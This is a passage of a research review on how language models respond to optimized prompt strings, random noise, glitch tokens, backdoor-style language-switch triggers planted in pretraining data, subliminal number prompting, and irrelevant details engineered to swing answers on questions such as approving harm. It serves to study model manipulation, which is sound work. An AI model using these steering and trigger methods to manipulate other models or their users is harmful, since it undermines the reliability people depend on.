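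Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran their shuffling test with the last token kept in place. They expected the order of the other tokens to matter little, but the overlap between the old and new outputs rose only from 0.03 to 0.06. They suggest that shuffling breaks up short sequences that belong together, such as the pieces of a split word. In the evil-twins paper, whether twins withstood shuffling depended on the model family.

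The same tests gave similar results for readable text. Rakotonirina and colleagues started from Wikipedia passages with an average of 39 tokens and could delete 61% of the tokens without changing what the model wrote next. For example, "the Government for" was unnecessary in "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", which the model continued with a clause about the Treasury. The larger share of unnecessary tokens is expected because these passages were much longer than the strings and had not been optimized to produce a particular output. The passages also had keywords, easily replaced fillers and a crucial last token. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimized strings work because of how models process text in general.

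### What happens inside the model

Cherepanova and Zou compared how models represent optimized strings, random strings and natural prompts. They took the list of numbers in the final layer at each prompt's last token and used a method called UMAP to reduce each list to a point on a flat map. For both LLaMA 2 models, the three groups formed separate clusters. For Vicuna, the optimized strings lay between the other two groups. Strings from the older AutoPrompt search fell in the same cluster as those from the newer search, so the cluster is not specific to one search method.

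The clusters may have little to do with how the models read the strings. The model chooses its next token from the same list used to compare the prompts, so prompts that lead to different kinds of reply should be far apart. Successful strings lead to a sentence chosen in advance, while random strings usually lead to a reply saying that the message makes no sense.

Comparing twins with their originals reduces this problem, because both lead to similar outputs. Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained simple classifiers on the numbers at the last token, layer by layer, to tell the two apart. The classifiers were highly accurate even when they used only a few of the numbers. They were close to chance at separating two sets of readable prompts, and at separating readable prompts from randomly generated ones. The last result is hard to reconcile with Cherepanova and Zou's separate cluster for random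 strings.

The classifiers may have detected something fairly trivial. One twin of a request for a web address ends in the single token "?)." where the original ends in a full stop. A classifier that uses only the last position could succeed by recognising such odd endings.

Melamed and colleagues tested whether the distinguishing numbers matter by setting them to zero and checking how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. They expected these tokens to change more for the twins than for the readable prompts, but in most layers the difference was small. The numbers that best identify a twin are therefore not a mechanism that only twins depend on.

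They also converted the state at each layer into token probabilities and measured how far each twin's probabilities were from its original's. In models with chat training, the two were similar in the early layers, gradually diverged in the middle and became similar again in the last few. In models without chat training, the two differed more from the start but also converged sharply at the end. The models therefore seem to reach similar predictions for a twin and its original through different intermediate states.

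Earlier work had argued that models process these strings through different internal paths than readable text. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested two small OPT models on completing facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. For that question, one optimized string put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place's name and worked better than reasonable readable wordings. Across all the tasks, such strings retrieved 43% and 46% of the facts from the two models, compared with 30% and 29% for readable prompts.

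Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units were active in the models' feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. Some difference is expected, because prompts with different tokens activate different units whether or not the model has a separate path for each type. The overlap between types was also higher in the larger model.

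They then asked what text activates the units that are typical of each type of prompt and strongly affect the output. In the smaller model, units typical of readable prompts responded to ordinary words such as "why" and "noticed", while those typical of optimized strings often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". This is weak evidence that models handle optimized strings partly as code, because only four units in each model met the criteria for these strings, and those in the larger model responded to more ordinary words.

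The strings depend on what a model has learned. When Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search on untrained copies of the larger model, the strings they found retrieved no facts in nearly every case.

### Comparison with implanted triggers

Researchers who study an implanted trigger know which string matters and what the model learned to do in response. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English–French models, added three-word Latin phrases to the pretraining data as triggers. One makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether these triggers have their own mechanism or use the parts of the model that normally determine the output language.

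They used a three-step method to study attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each mix information between positions in their own way.

1. They ran the model on English text followed by the real trigger and recorded each head's average output.
2. They ran it again with a fake Latin phrase of the same length, inserted the recorded output of one head, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The ten heads with the largest effects were the trigger heads.
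3. They repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing French or German text with English text. This gave the ten heads that matter most for the output language in normal use.

The overlap between the two lists ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes, where overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For lists of ten, that means three to six heads in common. The overlap expected by chance is below 0.01.

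The reuse is substantial but incomplete, since at least four of the ten trigger heads were not on the other list. In a second test, disabling the shared heads made German continuations less predictable to the models, as expected if the heads matter, but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

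*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the model with 8 billion parameters. Early layers gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that classifiers trained on ordinary French and English label as English. The last layer converts it into higher probabilities for French words. Models processed the twins in a broadly similar way, with unusual states in the middle and normal predictions at the end, although the two studies measured different things.

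The trigger's three words behaved much like keywords, but each word depended on having its three tokens in the right order. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the words, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70%. When they scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model preferred French after only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

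If optimized strings have the same structure, the two accounts describe different levels: a few units of meaning could produce most of a string's effect, while each unit consists of several tokens that have to stay together. That would explain why shuffling single tokens is so destructive, and it fits Rakotonirina and colleagues' suggestion about broken sequences. Nobody seems to have tested this by moving whole groups of tokens in optimized strings.

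Research on the same triggers also gives a reason for caution about classifiers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used a second network to separate the model's internal states into features and looked for those that respond to a trigger. Some features in the attention layers and small networks detected it very reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch of language. Removing features from the running total that each layer passes to the next worked much better, and in one case reduced the share of French output by 79 percentage points. A feature that identifies a trigger is therefore not necessarily what makes it work. Melamed and colleagues found the same when they zeroed the numbers that identify twins.

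Nobody trained the models to respond to optimized strings, so these strings can only work through mechanisms that developed for other text. Even triggers that a model has learned reuse some of its normal parts, which makes it more plausible that optimized strings do the same. It is less clear which parts optimized strings use. Kervadec and colleagues' results point to units for code and symbols, but Lasnier and colleagues' method has the advantage of measuring how much each part contributes to a known behaviour. Applying it to optimized strings that make a model answer in German, for instance, would allow a direct comparison with the triggers.

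### How models can tolerate noise when the strings are so fragile

Models answered many questions correctly from Duan and colleagues' unreadable texts, despite all the noise in them. This may seem odd, since changing one token stops most optimized strings from working.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as success. Suppose that at one token of a 15-token target, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and a rival 0.40, and a small change to the string swaps these probabilities. Greedy decoding now picks the rival, so the output no longer matches the target exactly. But if the other 14 probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of the target rises by less than 1%. The criterion is much looser for a question about which company launched a product, because any reply that names the company is correct.

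Rakotonirina and colleagues saw the same thing in their replacements. In every position except the last, a significant share of the replacements changed the output only mildly, as in the example of the largest city in Canada. An exact-match test would count these mild changes as failures.

The strings also differ in how much information they have to supply. In Cherepanova and Zou's experiments, 20 tokens had to determine every word of a sentence, which leaves little redundancy to make up for a missing token. Duan and colleagues' texts came with a question in plain English that helped the model pick out the relevant words, so losing a token that the question didn't depend on might make no difference.

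The search scores a string only by how likely it makes the target, not by whether the string would still work after a change, so it doesn't favour robust strings over fragile ones. When almost every neighbouring string fails, the search has probably found a rare combination.

Keywords can therefore account for much of what an output is about, while its exact wording depends on many tokens together. The best test would be to look at what a model writes when an altered string no longer produces its exact target. If keywords determine the subject, the output should usually stay on it. Cherepanova and Zou counted only exact matches in their fragility tests, so they recorded a failure whether a string produced nearly the right sentence or something unrelated.

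## How models respond to random strings that nobody selected

Most meaningless strings don't affect language models the way optimized strings do. Chat models usually reply to a random string by describing the message as garbled, perhaps suggesting a cause, and asking what the user meant.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sent short, random-looking strings of characters from several scripts to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OLMo-3-7B described one string as "encoded or ciphered text". Nemotron-Nano-9B, a small Nvidia model, suggested a corrupted file or a Japanese or Korean character encoding. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, replied to another string that the message seemed to be garbled.

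Eshra and colleagues printed these replies as examples and did not count how many replies took this form. But most replies were fairly short, with a median length of 66 tokens for OLMo, 329 for GPT-OSS-20B and 386 for Nemotron, including any reasoning before the answer.

Random strings can influence the subject of a reply. One random string ended in "sexkontakte", German for sexual contacts. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more than 2,000 tokens about whether this was a request for sexual content, then refused. This single recognisable word had the same kind of effect as the keywords in optimized strings.

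### Preferences that remain without meaningful input

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how far a model's next-token probabilities are from an even choice. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with probabilities $p_i$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{ED}(p)=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log V},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{V}p_i\log p_i.$$

This measure is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one token. Hryszko recorded it at every position in 31,200 texts of about 500 tokens each, generated by seven models.

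Four of the models received both meaningful and "neutral" prompts. The meaningful prompts were Wikipedia articles, news, fiction and code. Three of these models, Gemma-2-27B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, are transformers, the standard design with attention layers. The fourth, Mamba2-2.7B, has no attention layers and instead carries forward a running summary of the text. The table gives the average values.

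| Prompt | Three transformers | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful text | 0.338 | 0.670 |
| All neutral prompts | 0.297 | 0.620 |
| Empty | 0.314 | 0.704 |
| A stub such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 |
| A request for random output | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 |

With neutral prompts, the transformers kept 87% to 89% of the value for meaningful text, and Mamba2 kept 93%. Hryszko concludes that most of a model's departure from an even choice comes from its weights rather than the prompt. But only the last two rows are noise, and their share is lower, at 79% to 85%.

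These percentages also make the effect of noise look small. Mamba2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a value of 0.670 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely tokens. With random characters as the prompt, the equivalent number was 145, which is four times as many but still a tiny part of the vocabulary.

The values for the transformers seem implausibly low. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 0.338 corresponds to about 2,400 equally likely choices, while the large GPT-2 has a perplexity of only about 16 on Wikipedia text. Hryszko proposes a comparison with word frequencies but does not make it. If the second most common token is half as frequent as the first, the third is one third as frequent as the first, and so on, a vocabulary of 150,000 gives a value of 0.31. A transformer writing fluent text should be far above that, because it also uses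 the context.

The transformers' values also varied within each text almost as much as numbers between 0 and 1 with this average can, so nearly every position must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. An error in recording the probabilities at many positions would explain this. The Mamba2 results show no sign of such an error.

For all four models, an average over 500 positions also reveals little about the point where the model has read only noise. After the first few tokens, most of what a model reads is its own output. Once it has written "Your message appears to be", the next words are easy to predict whatever the message was.

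The general conclusion still holds, since any trained model is more likely to produce some tokens than others. When the input gives no guidance, a model writes the kinds of text that training has made likely, which for a chat model include requests for clarification. An optimized string has to overcome these tendencies to produce its target. Random characters may make that slightly easier than an empty prompt would, because they weakened the tendencies more in both kinds of model.

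### Replies that never end

Eshra and colleagues were mainly interested in rare, extreme replies. They generated prompts from the embeddings of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than drawing tokens evenly from a vocabulary.

1. They drew 200 random numbers from a bell curve.
2. Fixed random transformations turned these numbers into 40 lists, one for each position in the prompt, centred on the average of the small model's embeddings and shaped by their spread.
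3. They replaced each list with the token whose embedding was nearest.
4. They converted the 40 tokens to text and sent it to the model they were testing.

In other runs they used the tested model's own embeddings instead.

To estimate the probability of very long replies, they borrowed a method that engineers use for rare failures, called subset simulation. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies. They then made small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, rejecting any change that brought the reply below the length of the shortest one they had kept. This produced 1,000 prompts that represent the top tenth, and they repeated the selection until enough replies reached the limit. If $n$ of the 1,000 prompts in the last set do so after $k$ rounds of selection, the estimated probability is

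$$\hat p=0.1^{k}\times\frac{n}{1000}.$$

For GPT-OSS-20B, the longest tenth of the first replies each had at least 1,425 tokens. Of the 1,000 prompts in the next set, 182 led to replies of 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimate is $0.1\times0.182$, or 1.8%. When at least 20 of the first 200 prompts reached the limit, Eshra and colleagues used that share as the estimate.

The table gives the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens.

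| Model | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings | Prompts from the model's own embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | Not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 54.5% |
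| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | Not tested |

Many of the long replies were loops. GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Wait, I'm stuck" again and again. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification, labelled it final, revised it, and repeated this until it reached the limit. In another reply it went through more than 370 things it might say it could write, from stories and poems to dragons and unicorns. OLMo-3-7B began by describing the input sensibly and ended with a long run of lion emoji.

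These loops mostly elaborate on the default reply. The random string strongly affects the length, but it doesn't make the model write a text that anyone chose.

Eshra and colleagues stress that the rates depend on how they generated the prompts and are not estimates for ordinary use. The open models used greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely because no random choice can break the pattern, while the commercial models used their normal random sampling. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowers the model's rate. Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on every prompt, but without a test on ordinary questions, it is unclear whether the random strings contributed.

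The subset simulation results agreed with direct sampling in the four cases that Eshra and colleagues checked. The smallest estimates, such as the one for Claude, are less certain.

### Stray tokens in a model's own reasoning

Models often cope well with noise inside otherwise meaningful text. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a reasoning model from Zyphra that sometimes inserted a random token while working through a problem. In one example, the model produced an unrelated character while counting the underscores in a formula, then went back to the formula. They report that the text after the stray token seems to "mostly ignore it".

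The stray tokens came from random sampling. Where they appeared, the three most likely tokens typically had 70% of the probability between them, and the rest was spread over many unlikely tokens. The most likely token was a sensible continuation, often "the", but the program occasionally drew an unlikely one. In the worst version of the model, 19.9% of replies contained suspected stray tokens. Excluding extremely unlikely tokens from the draw reduced this to 0.1%.

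The evidence for recovery consists of seven printed examples, and Washbourne and colleagues did not measure whether the stray tokens affected the final answers. They warn that training can reinforce the habit of producing stray tokens, because when reasoning that contains one reaches the right answer, training rewards the whole text, including the stray token.

A single token can do much more damage if it fits into the reasoning. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies tokens that trigger failures in mathematical reasoning. On a set of school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 23% of attempts when it continued from the first such token, and in 60% when the researchers deleted that token. These tokens may do more damage than a stray foreign character because the model can build on a plausible wrong step. A random string also has more influence as a whole message than as an interruption,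 perhaps because the model then has no meaningful text of its own to return to.

### The discovery of glitch tokens

Two of Zyphra's seven stray tokens were placeholders, vocabulary entries that developers reserve without assigning them any text. A model has little or no chance to learn what such a token means. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that some tokens with real text have the same problem.

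They were developing a search for prompts that produce a chosen output, and to understand the embeddings they sorted them into clusters. The same strange tokens kept appearing nearest to the cluster centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

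Rumbelow and Watkins then asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A few thousand failed or looked doubtful, and a second test with ChatGPT reduced these to 374. They judged 241 of them "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT expanded the fragment "ignty" to "sovereignty". The other 133 drew stranger responses from the GPT-3 model, including evasions, insults, unrelated words and remarks such as "You are a banana."

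Some of the GPT-3 replies also changed from one attempt to the next under greedy decoding. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model was so uncertain that its top choices for the next token were often nearly tied, and rounding errors changed which one ranked first. Consistent with this guess, *GlitchMiner* (2024) reports that models' predictions are more uncertain for glitch tokens than for normal ones.

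The programmer Simon Willison discussed another example in June 2023, when GPT-4 was still misreading the token " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The name may come from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. This would fit Land and Bartolo's explanation if the developers built the tokenizer from text that included the forum but left the forum out of the training data. Rumbelow and Watkins had suspected the same of tokens that seem to come from online shops and game logs.

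By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer reacted strangely to the tokens they had published, although an older OpenAI model still did.

### Glitch tokens in current models

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary.

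That is far more than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo confirmed, but the definition is much broader. It includes failures to count characters, a task that is hard for language models in general. If the definition is limited to failures to repeat a token, the range falls to 6.8% to 9.6%. Even this probably includes many tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins would have called merely confused, such as "rastructure", which normally appears only inside a longer word.

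Rare tokens do not cause all of these failures. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same vocabulary, but the smaller model failed on 17.2% of it and the larger one on 12.4%, so some of the difference must come from the models' general ability.

An odd vocabulary entry can also be common in the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds groups of offensive or troubling tokens in a small Qwen model and attributes them to text that occurred too often in training, the opposite of what produces glitch tokens. Lennart Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) uses the embeddings of OpenAI's open model to infer that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that the size of an embedding depends on many things besides how often the token occurred.

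### Bad tokens and unfamiliar arrangements

A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that causes problems, whereas a random string may consist entirely of ordinary tokens in an order that did not appear in the model's training data. Tang and colleagues' repair method separates the two cases by replacing each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. For example, "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, is a glitch token. The model described a game about building forts when given the single token, and described the icon library when given the replacement.

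On average, 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tests after the replacement. In a separate test on five models, accuracy on questions and copying tasks that contained glitch tokens rose from 45% to 68%. The text was the same before and after, so the single token must have caused most of these failures.

The replacements are also unfamiliar arrangements of tokens, because the tokenizer would normally never split the text that way. Models handled them much better than one badly trained token, but Tang and colleagues had searched for the best split for each token. When they used a fixed rule that undid the last merge, only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens passed in the three models they tried.

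In a 2026 case, familiar tokens also produced very strange output. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the message "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude Opus 5 write as if it were completing the user's message. In *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"*, a blogger reports sending the same model punctuation 649 times. One reply was a text about a cartographer, roughly 5,000 tokens long. The effect is not reliable, since the first attempt described in *What Claude saw below* got a normal reply saying that nothing had arrived.

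Tang and colleagues cite this as an example of a glitch token, but the message contains only common words and punctuation. A better explanation, which *Opus 5 Glitch Text* also suggests, is that the model treats the user's turn as unfinished and continues it, as a model without chat training would. An almost empty message can therefore make a chat model continue the user's text instead of replying to it.

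Random strings usually combine both problems. If a model can't repeat 6.8% to 9.6% of the tokens in its vocabulary, a random string of 20 tokens has a 76% to 87% chance of containing at least one of them. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 18%. Experimenters who want to study unfamiliar arrangements would have to exclude these tokens first.

Eshra and colleagues' prompts may contain especially many glitch tokens. Their method picks the tokens nearest to random points, and these points tend to lie closer to the centre of the embeddings than most tokens do. Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens near the centre in the older GPT models. Glitch tokens could explain why Nemotron-Nano-9B and GPT-OSS-20B reached the length limit much more often with prompts from their own embeddings. But Mistral and OLMo showed the opposite pattern, so glitch tokens can't be the whole explanation.

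### How common steering strings might be

Nobody in these studies checked whether any random string produced a particular sentence, and samples of this size were very unlikely to include one that did. If none of 1,000 random strings produced the sentence, that would show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such strings do.

Even a much smaller share could be an enormous number of strings. At 4 bits per token, a sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of about 1 in $10^{24}$. If replies to noise were as varied as ordinary text, about one random string in $10^{24}$ would produce that sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would be around $10^{66}$ of the $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. The true number is far lower because models give stock replies to noise, and for some sentences it may be zero.

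Subset simulation could directly estimate how often random strings make a model write a particular sentence, if experimenters ranked the strings by the sentence's conditional perplexity instead of by the length of the reply. No one seems to have tried this. Strings that influence only the subject of a reply must be far more common than strings that determine its exact words, since one recognisable word in a random string can be enough to influence the subject.

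## Steering by irrelevant words and numbers

Ordinary readable text can steer a model even when it has no bearing on the question. This kind of steering is easier to study than steering by strange strings, because researchers can vary one word or number at a time and measure how much the answer changes.

### Numbers that change a favourite animal

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. With the number 087, the probability of "owl" rose from 1%, enough to put it among the five most likely tokens. They call this subliminal prompting, and it worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

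They were trying to explain a related effect called subliminal learning. A model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls. The two effects may have different causes. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* attributes subliminal learning to a small set of tokens where models with different preferences would write different things, and reports that the effect does not require a general link between number tokens and animal tokens.

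A jump from 1% to 90% is hard to interpret without testing other numbers for comparison. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *Thought Virus* that talking about randomly chosen numbers can also greatly change how often a model names a particular animal, and that earlier work did not always report this comparison.

### The token-entanglement explanation

Zur and colleagues suggest that some number tokens and animal tokens are "entangled", meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. The idea depends on how a model scores tokens. Token $i$ gets the score $u_i=w_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final list of numbers and $w_i$ is the token's own list.

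1. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but $h$ has only a few thousand numbers. Only a few thousand directions can all be at right angles to each other, so the lists of many tokens must overlap in direction.
2. An instruction to love owls moves $h$ towards the list for "owl". If it adds $c\,w_{\text{owl}}$, the score of "owl" rises by $c\,\|w_{\text{owl}}\|^2$.
3. The score of "087" changes by $c\,w_{\text{owl}}\cdot w_{087}$. If the two lists point partly the same way, it rises too.
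4. The product is the same in either order, so anything that moves $h$ towards "087" also raises "owl".

Suppose both lists have length 1 and their product is 0.3. Raising the score of "owl" by 4 then raises the score of "087" by 1.2, which multiplies the probability of "087" by 3.3 relative to a token whose score did not change.

A strong link between "owl" and a number would require training to have placed the two tokens unusually close together. The limited number of dimensions does not force such a large overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token's list has 4,096 numbers, and two random lists of that size, scaled to length 1, typically have a dot product of about 0.016. Raising the score of "owl" by 4 would then change a typical number token's score by only 0.06.

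The fourth step also has a gap. In subliminal prompting, the number is in the input, but the lists $w_i$ govern the output. The explanation works only if the model is still more likely than usual to write "087" when it should name an animal.

The third step has direct support. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two small models to write a chosen token more often. The more similar another token's list was to the chosen token's, the more its score tended to rise, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Raising one token's score therefore raises its neighbours' scores, at least when training causes the rise.

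### How much the shared output space explains

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested the explanation on 18 animals, 1,110 number tokens and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The prompts tell the model that a number is its favourite and that it thinks about the number all the time, and instruct it to fill its answers with love for the number.

| Measure, averaged over the animals | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
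|---|---|---|
| Correlation between how likely an animal makes each number and how likely that number makes the animal | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Correlation between the similarity of their output lists and how likely the number makes the animal | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Control of the answer by a swapped internal state, averaged over depth | 0.254 | 0.540 |

If entanglement worked as described, the numbers that an animal makes more likely should also make that animal more likely. The two effects are related, but only weakly, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation. The similarity of the output lists accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in the smaller model and 1.2% in the larger one, and the correlation was lower in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals.

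For the last row, Velmurugan ran the model with one number, the donor, and copied its internal state at the position where the answer begins. He inserted this state at the same depth in a run with another number, the recipient, and let that run finish. He then compared the result with the two normal runs:

$$z(\text{swapped})=\alpha+\beta\,z(\text{donor})+\gamma\,z(\text{recipient})+\text{error}$$

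Here $z$ is an animal's score minus the average score of the other animals. A $\beta$ near 1 and a $\gamma$ near 0 mean that the copied state determines the answer. At the end, $\beta$ must be close to 1 because the model computes its next token from that state alone. Halfway through, $\beta$ was 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one.

The larger model's preference is therefore largely set by the middle layers, long before the model uses the output lists. Velmurugan argues that the fixed lists can't be the whole explanation if they predict behaviour less well in the larger model while the internal state determines the preference earlier. The low correlations support this argument better than the swap does, because the swap shows when the number's effect reaches the answer position but not how the number produced it.

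The blog post *was it owl a dream* raises a different doubt, that the "entangled" numbers may just be the upper end of random variation. In data for a small Llama model, an instruction to love peacocks raised the scores of the most affected number tokens by about 9, while an instruction to love octopuses raised none. The change depended mostly on the animal and hardly at all on the number. The author calls this one night's work and inconclusive. Entanglement is about why some numbers rise more than others, so a shift shared by all numbers doesn't refute it. But Velmurugan's weak correlations also suggest that many of those differences are noise.

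Numbers that a tokenizer splits cause a further problem. Llama 3.1 stores numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, but Qwen3 stores each digit separately, so the log-probability of a number is the sum over its digits. Using this sum, Velmurugan found no positive correlation among three-digit numbers in two small Qwen3 models (about −0.05 in both). Pooling one-, two- and three-digit numbers and averaging over the digits produced correlations of 0.10 and 0.23, which disappeared once he allowed for length. If numbers of one length score higher on both measures than numbers of another, pooling them creates a correlation that doesn't exist within any one length.

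Qwen2.5 also splits numbers into digits, so the number 23 is two tokens in the model that Zur and colleagues used. An explanation based on single tokens therefore does not directly cover their most striking result.

### Adding up small effects

Most irrelevant details affect an answer much less than the number 23 affected "cat". Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, examined whether many small effects add up. They put one of four kinds of irrelevant material before a question:

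- a list of ten animals
- a 20-sentence story about a walk, with ten possible wordings of each sentence
- the same story with typos in varying places
- a block of technical metadata, such as a region and a time

The three questions, each with two possible answers, were whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious.

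For each combination of material and question, Boix-Adsera and Tessler generated 12,000 random versions. They measured the log-odds of the two answers, which is the logarithm of one probability divided by the other, and fitted a simple sum:

$$\hat\ell(s)=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i(s_i)$$

The term $\beta_i(s_i)$ is the estimated effect of having item $s_i$ in position $i$. Across 16 models answering without reasoning, the sum of these terms typically explained about 75% of the variation among versions not used in the fit.

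Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so modest effects accumulate quickly. If ten details each double the odds of "yes", together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises a probability of 6% to 98.5%.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler then chose versions in which the estimated effects all pointed the same way. Qwen2.5-14B picked 7 with a probability of 99.3% after one list of animals, and 5 with the same probability after another. Each position changed the odds by an average factor of 2.7. In a six-sentence version of the story, new wordings raised Qwen3-8B's probability of approving the harm from 6% to 99.93%. Each sentence changed the odds by an average factor of about 5.3, so not all of these effects are very weak.

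The gap between the two extreme versions was on average about ten times the standard deviation among random versions. If the random versions followed a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 12,000 would be almost eight standard deviations apart. Choosing details by their estimated effects produced a somewhat larger gap than that, but much of the result comes from how strongly random irrelevant details affect the answer.

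Models that reason before answering were also susceptible. The table gives the probability of the named answer after the two extreme versions, with each probability estimated from 100 new replies.

| Model | Irrelevant material | Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | Yes, it is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | It prefers 5 | 1% | 99% |
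| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos | Yes, the harm is right | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees that the harm is right | 8% | 76% |

For the first three, Boix-Adsera and Tessler picked combinations where random versions had already produced mixed answers, so the results don't show how easily irrelevant details would change an answer that a model gives consistently.

Some of the details are also less irrelevant than they seem. Qwen2.5-32B approved the harm after a list with wasps, rats, vipers and locusts, and rejected it after one with penguins, red pandas and snow leopards. Phi-4 answered that it was conscious after a list with chimpanzees, dolphins and whales. People would recognise these associations, even though the animals are not evidence about the questions. A priority value of 5 in the metadata could account for much of the preference for the number 5. The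 typos are better evidence that details matter even when they have no relevant meaning.

Transfer between models fits this distinction. Lists of animals chosen using one model usually moved other models in the same direction, as did some wordings and metadata, but the typos did not transfer reliably. Associations between animals and ideas come from text that many models were trained on, whereas the effect of a misspelling may depend more on the individual model.

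Except in the metadata, most positions contributed to the combined effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculated an effective number of contributing positions,

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the contribution of position $i$. It equals the number of positions if all contribute equally, and 1 if a single position does everything. In their printed examples it was 9.3 out of 10 for a list of animals and 16.9 out of 20 for typos, but only 4.0 out of 12 for metadata.

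They also checked how independent the positions' effects were. They allowed either of two animals in each of ten positions and measured all 1,024 resulting lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separate effects of the positions accounted for 87.3% of the variation, and adding the interactions between pairs brought this to 96.8%. The sum of the effects was generally less accurate for lists that repeated an animal, which none of the random versions did.

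### Instructions unrelated to the task

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used irrelevant instructions to improve a model's answers. They had one model write standing instructions for another on subjects such as sealed chambers, night watches or silent rites, and banned words related to the task. They kept the instructions that led to the most correct answers and had the first model write variations on them.

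The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning about stories. PromptWizard is a program that improves instructions for a particular task. The general prompts are standard instructions that suit any task, such as a request to reason step by step.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
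| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84% | 39.61% | 42.74% |
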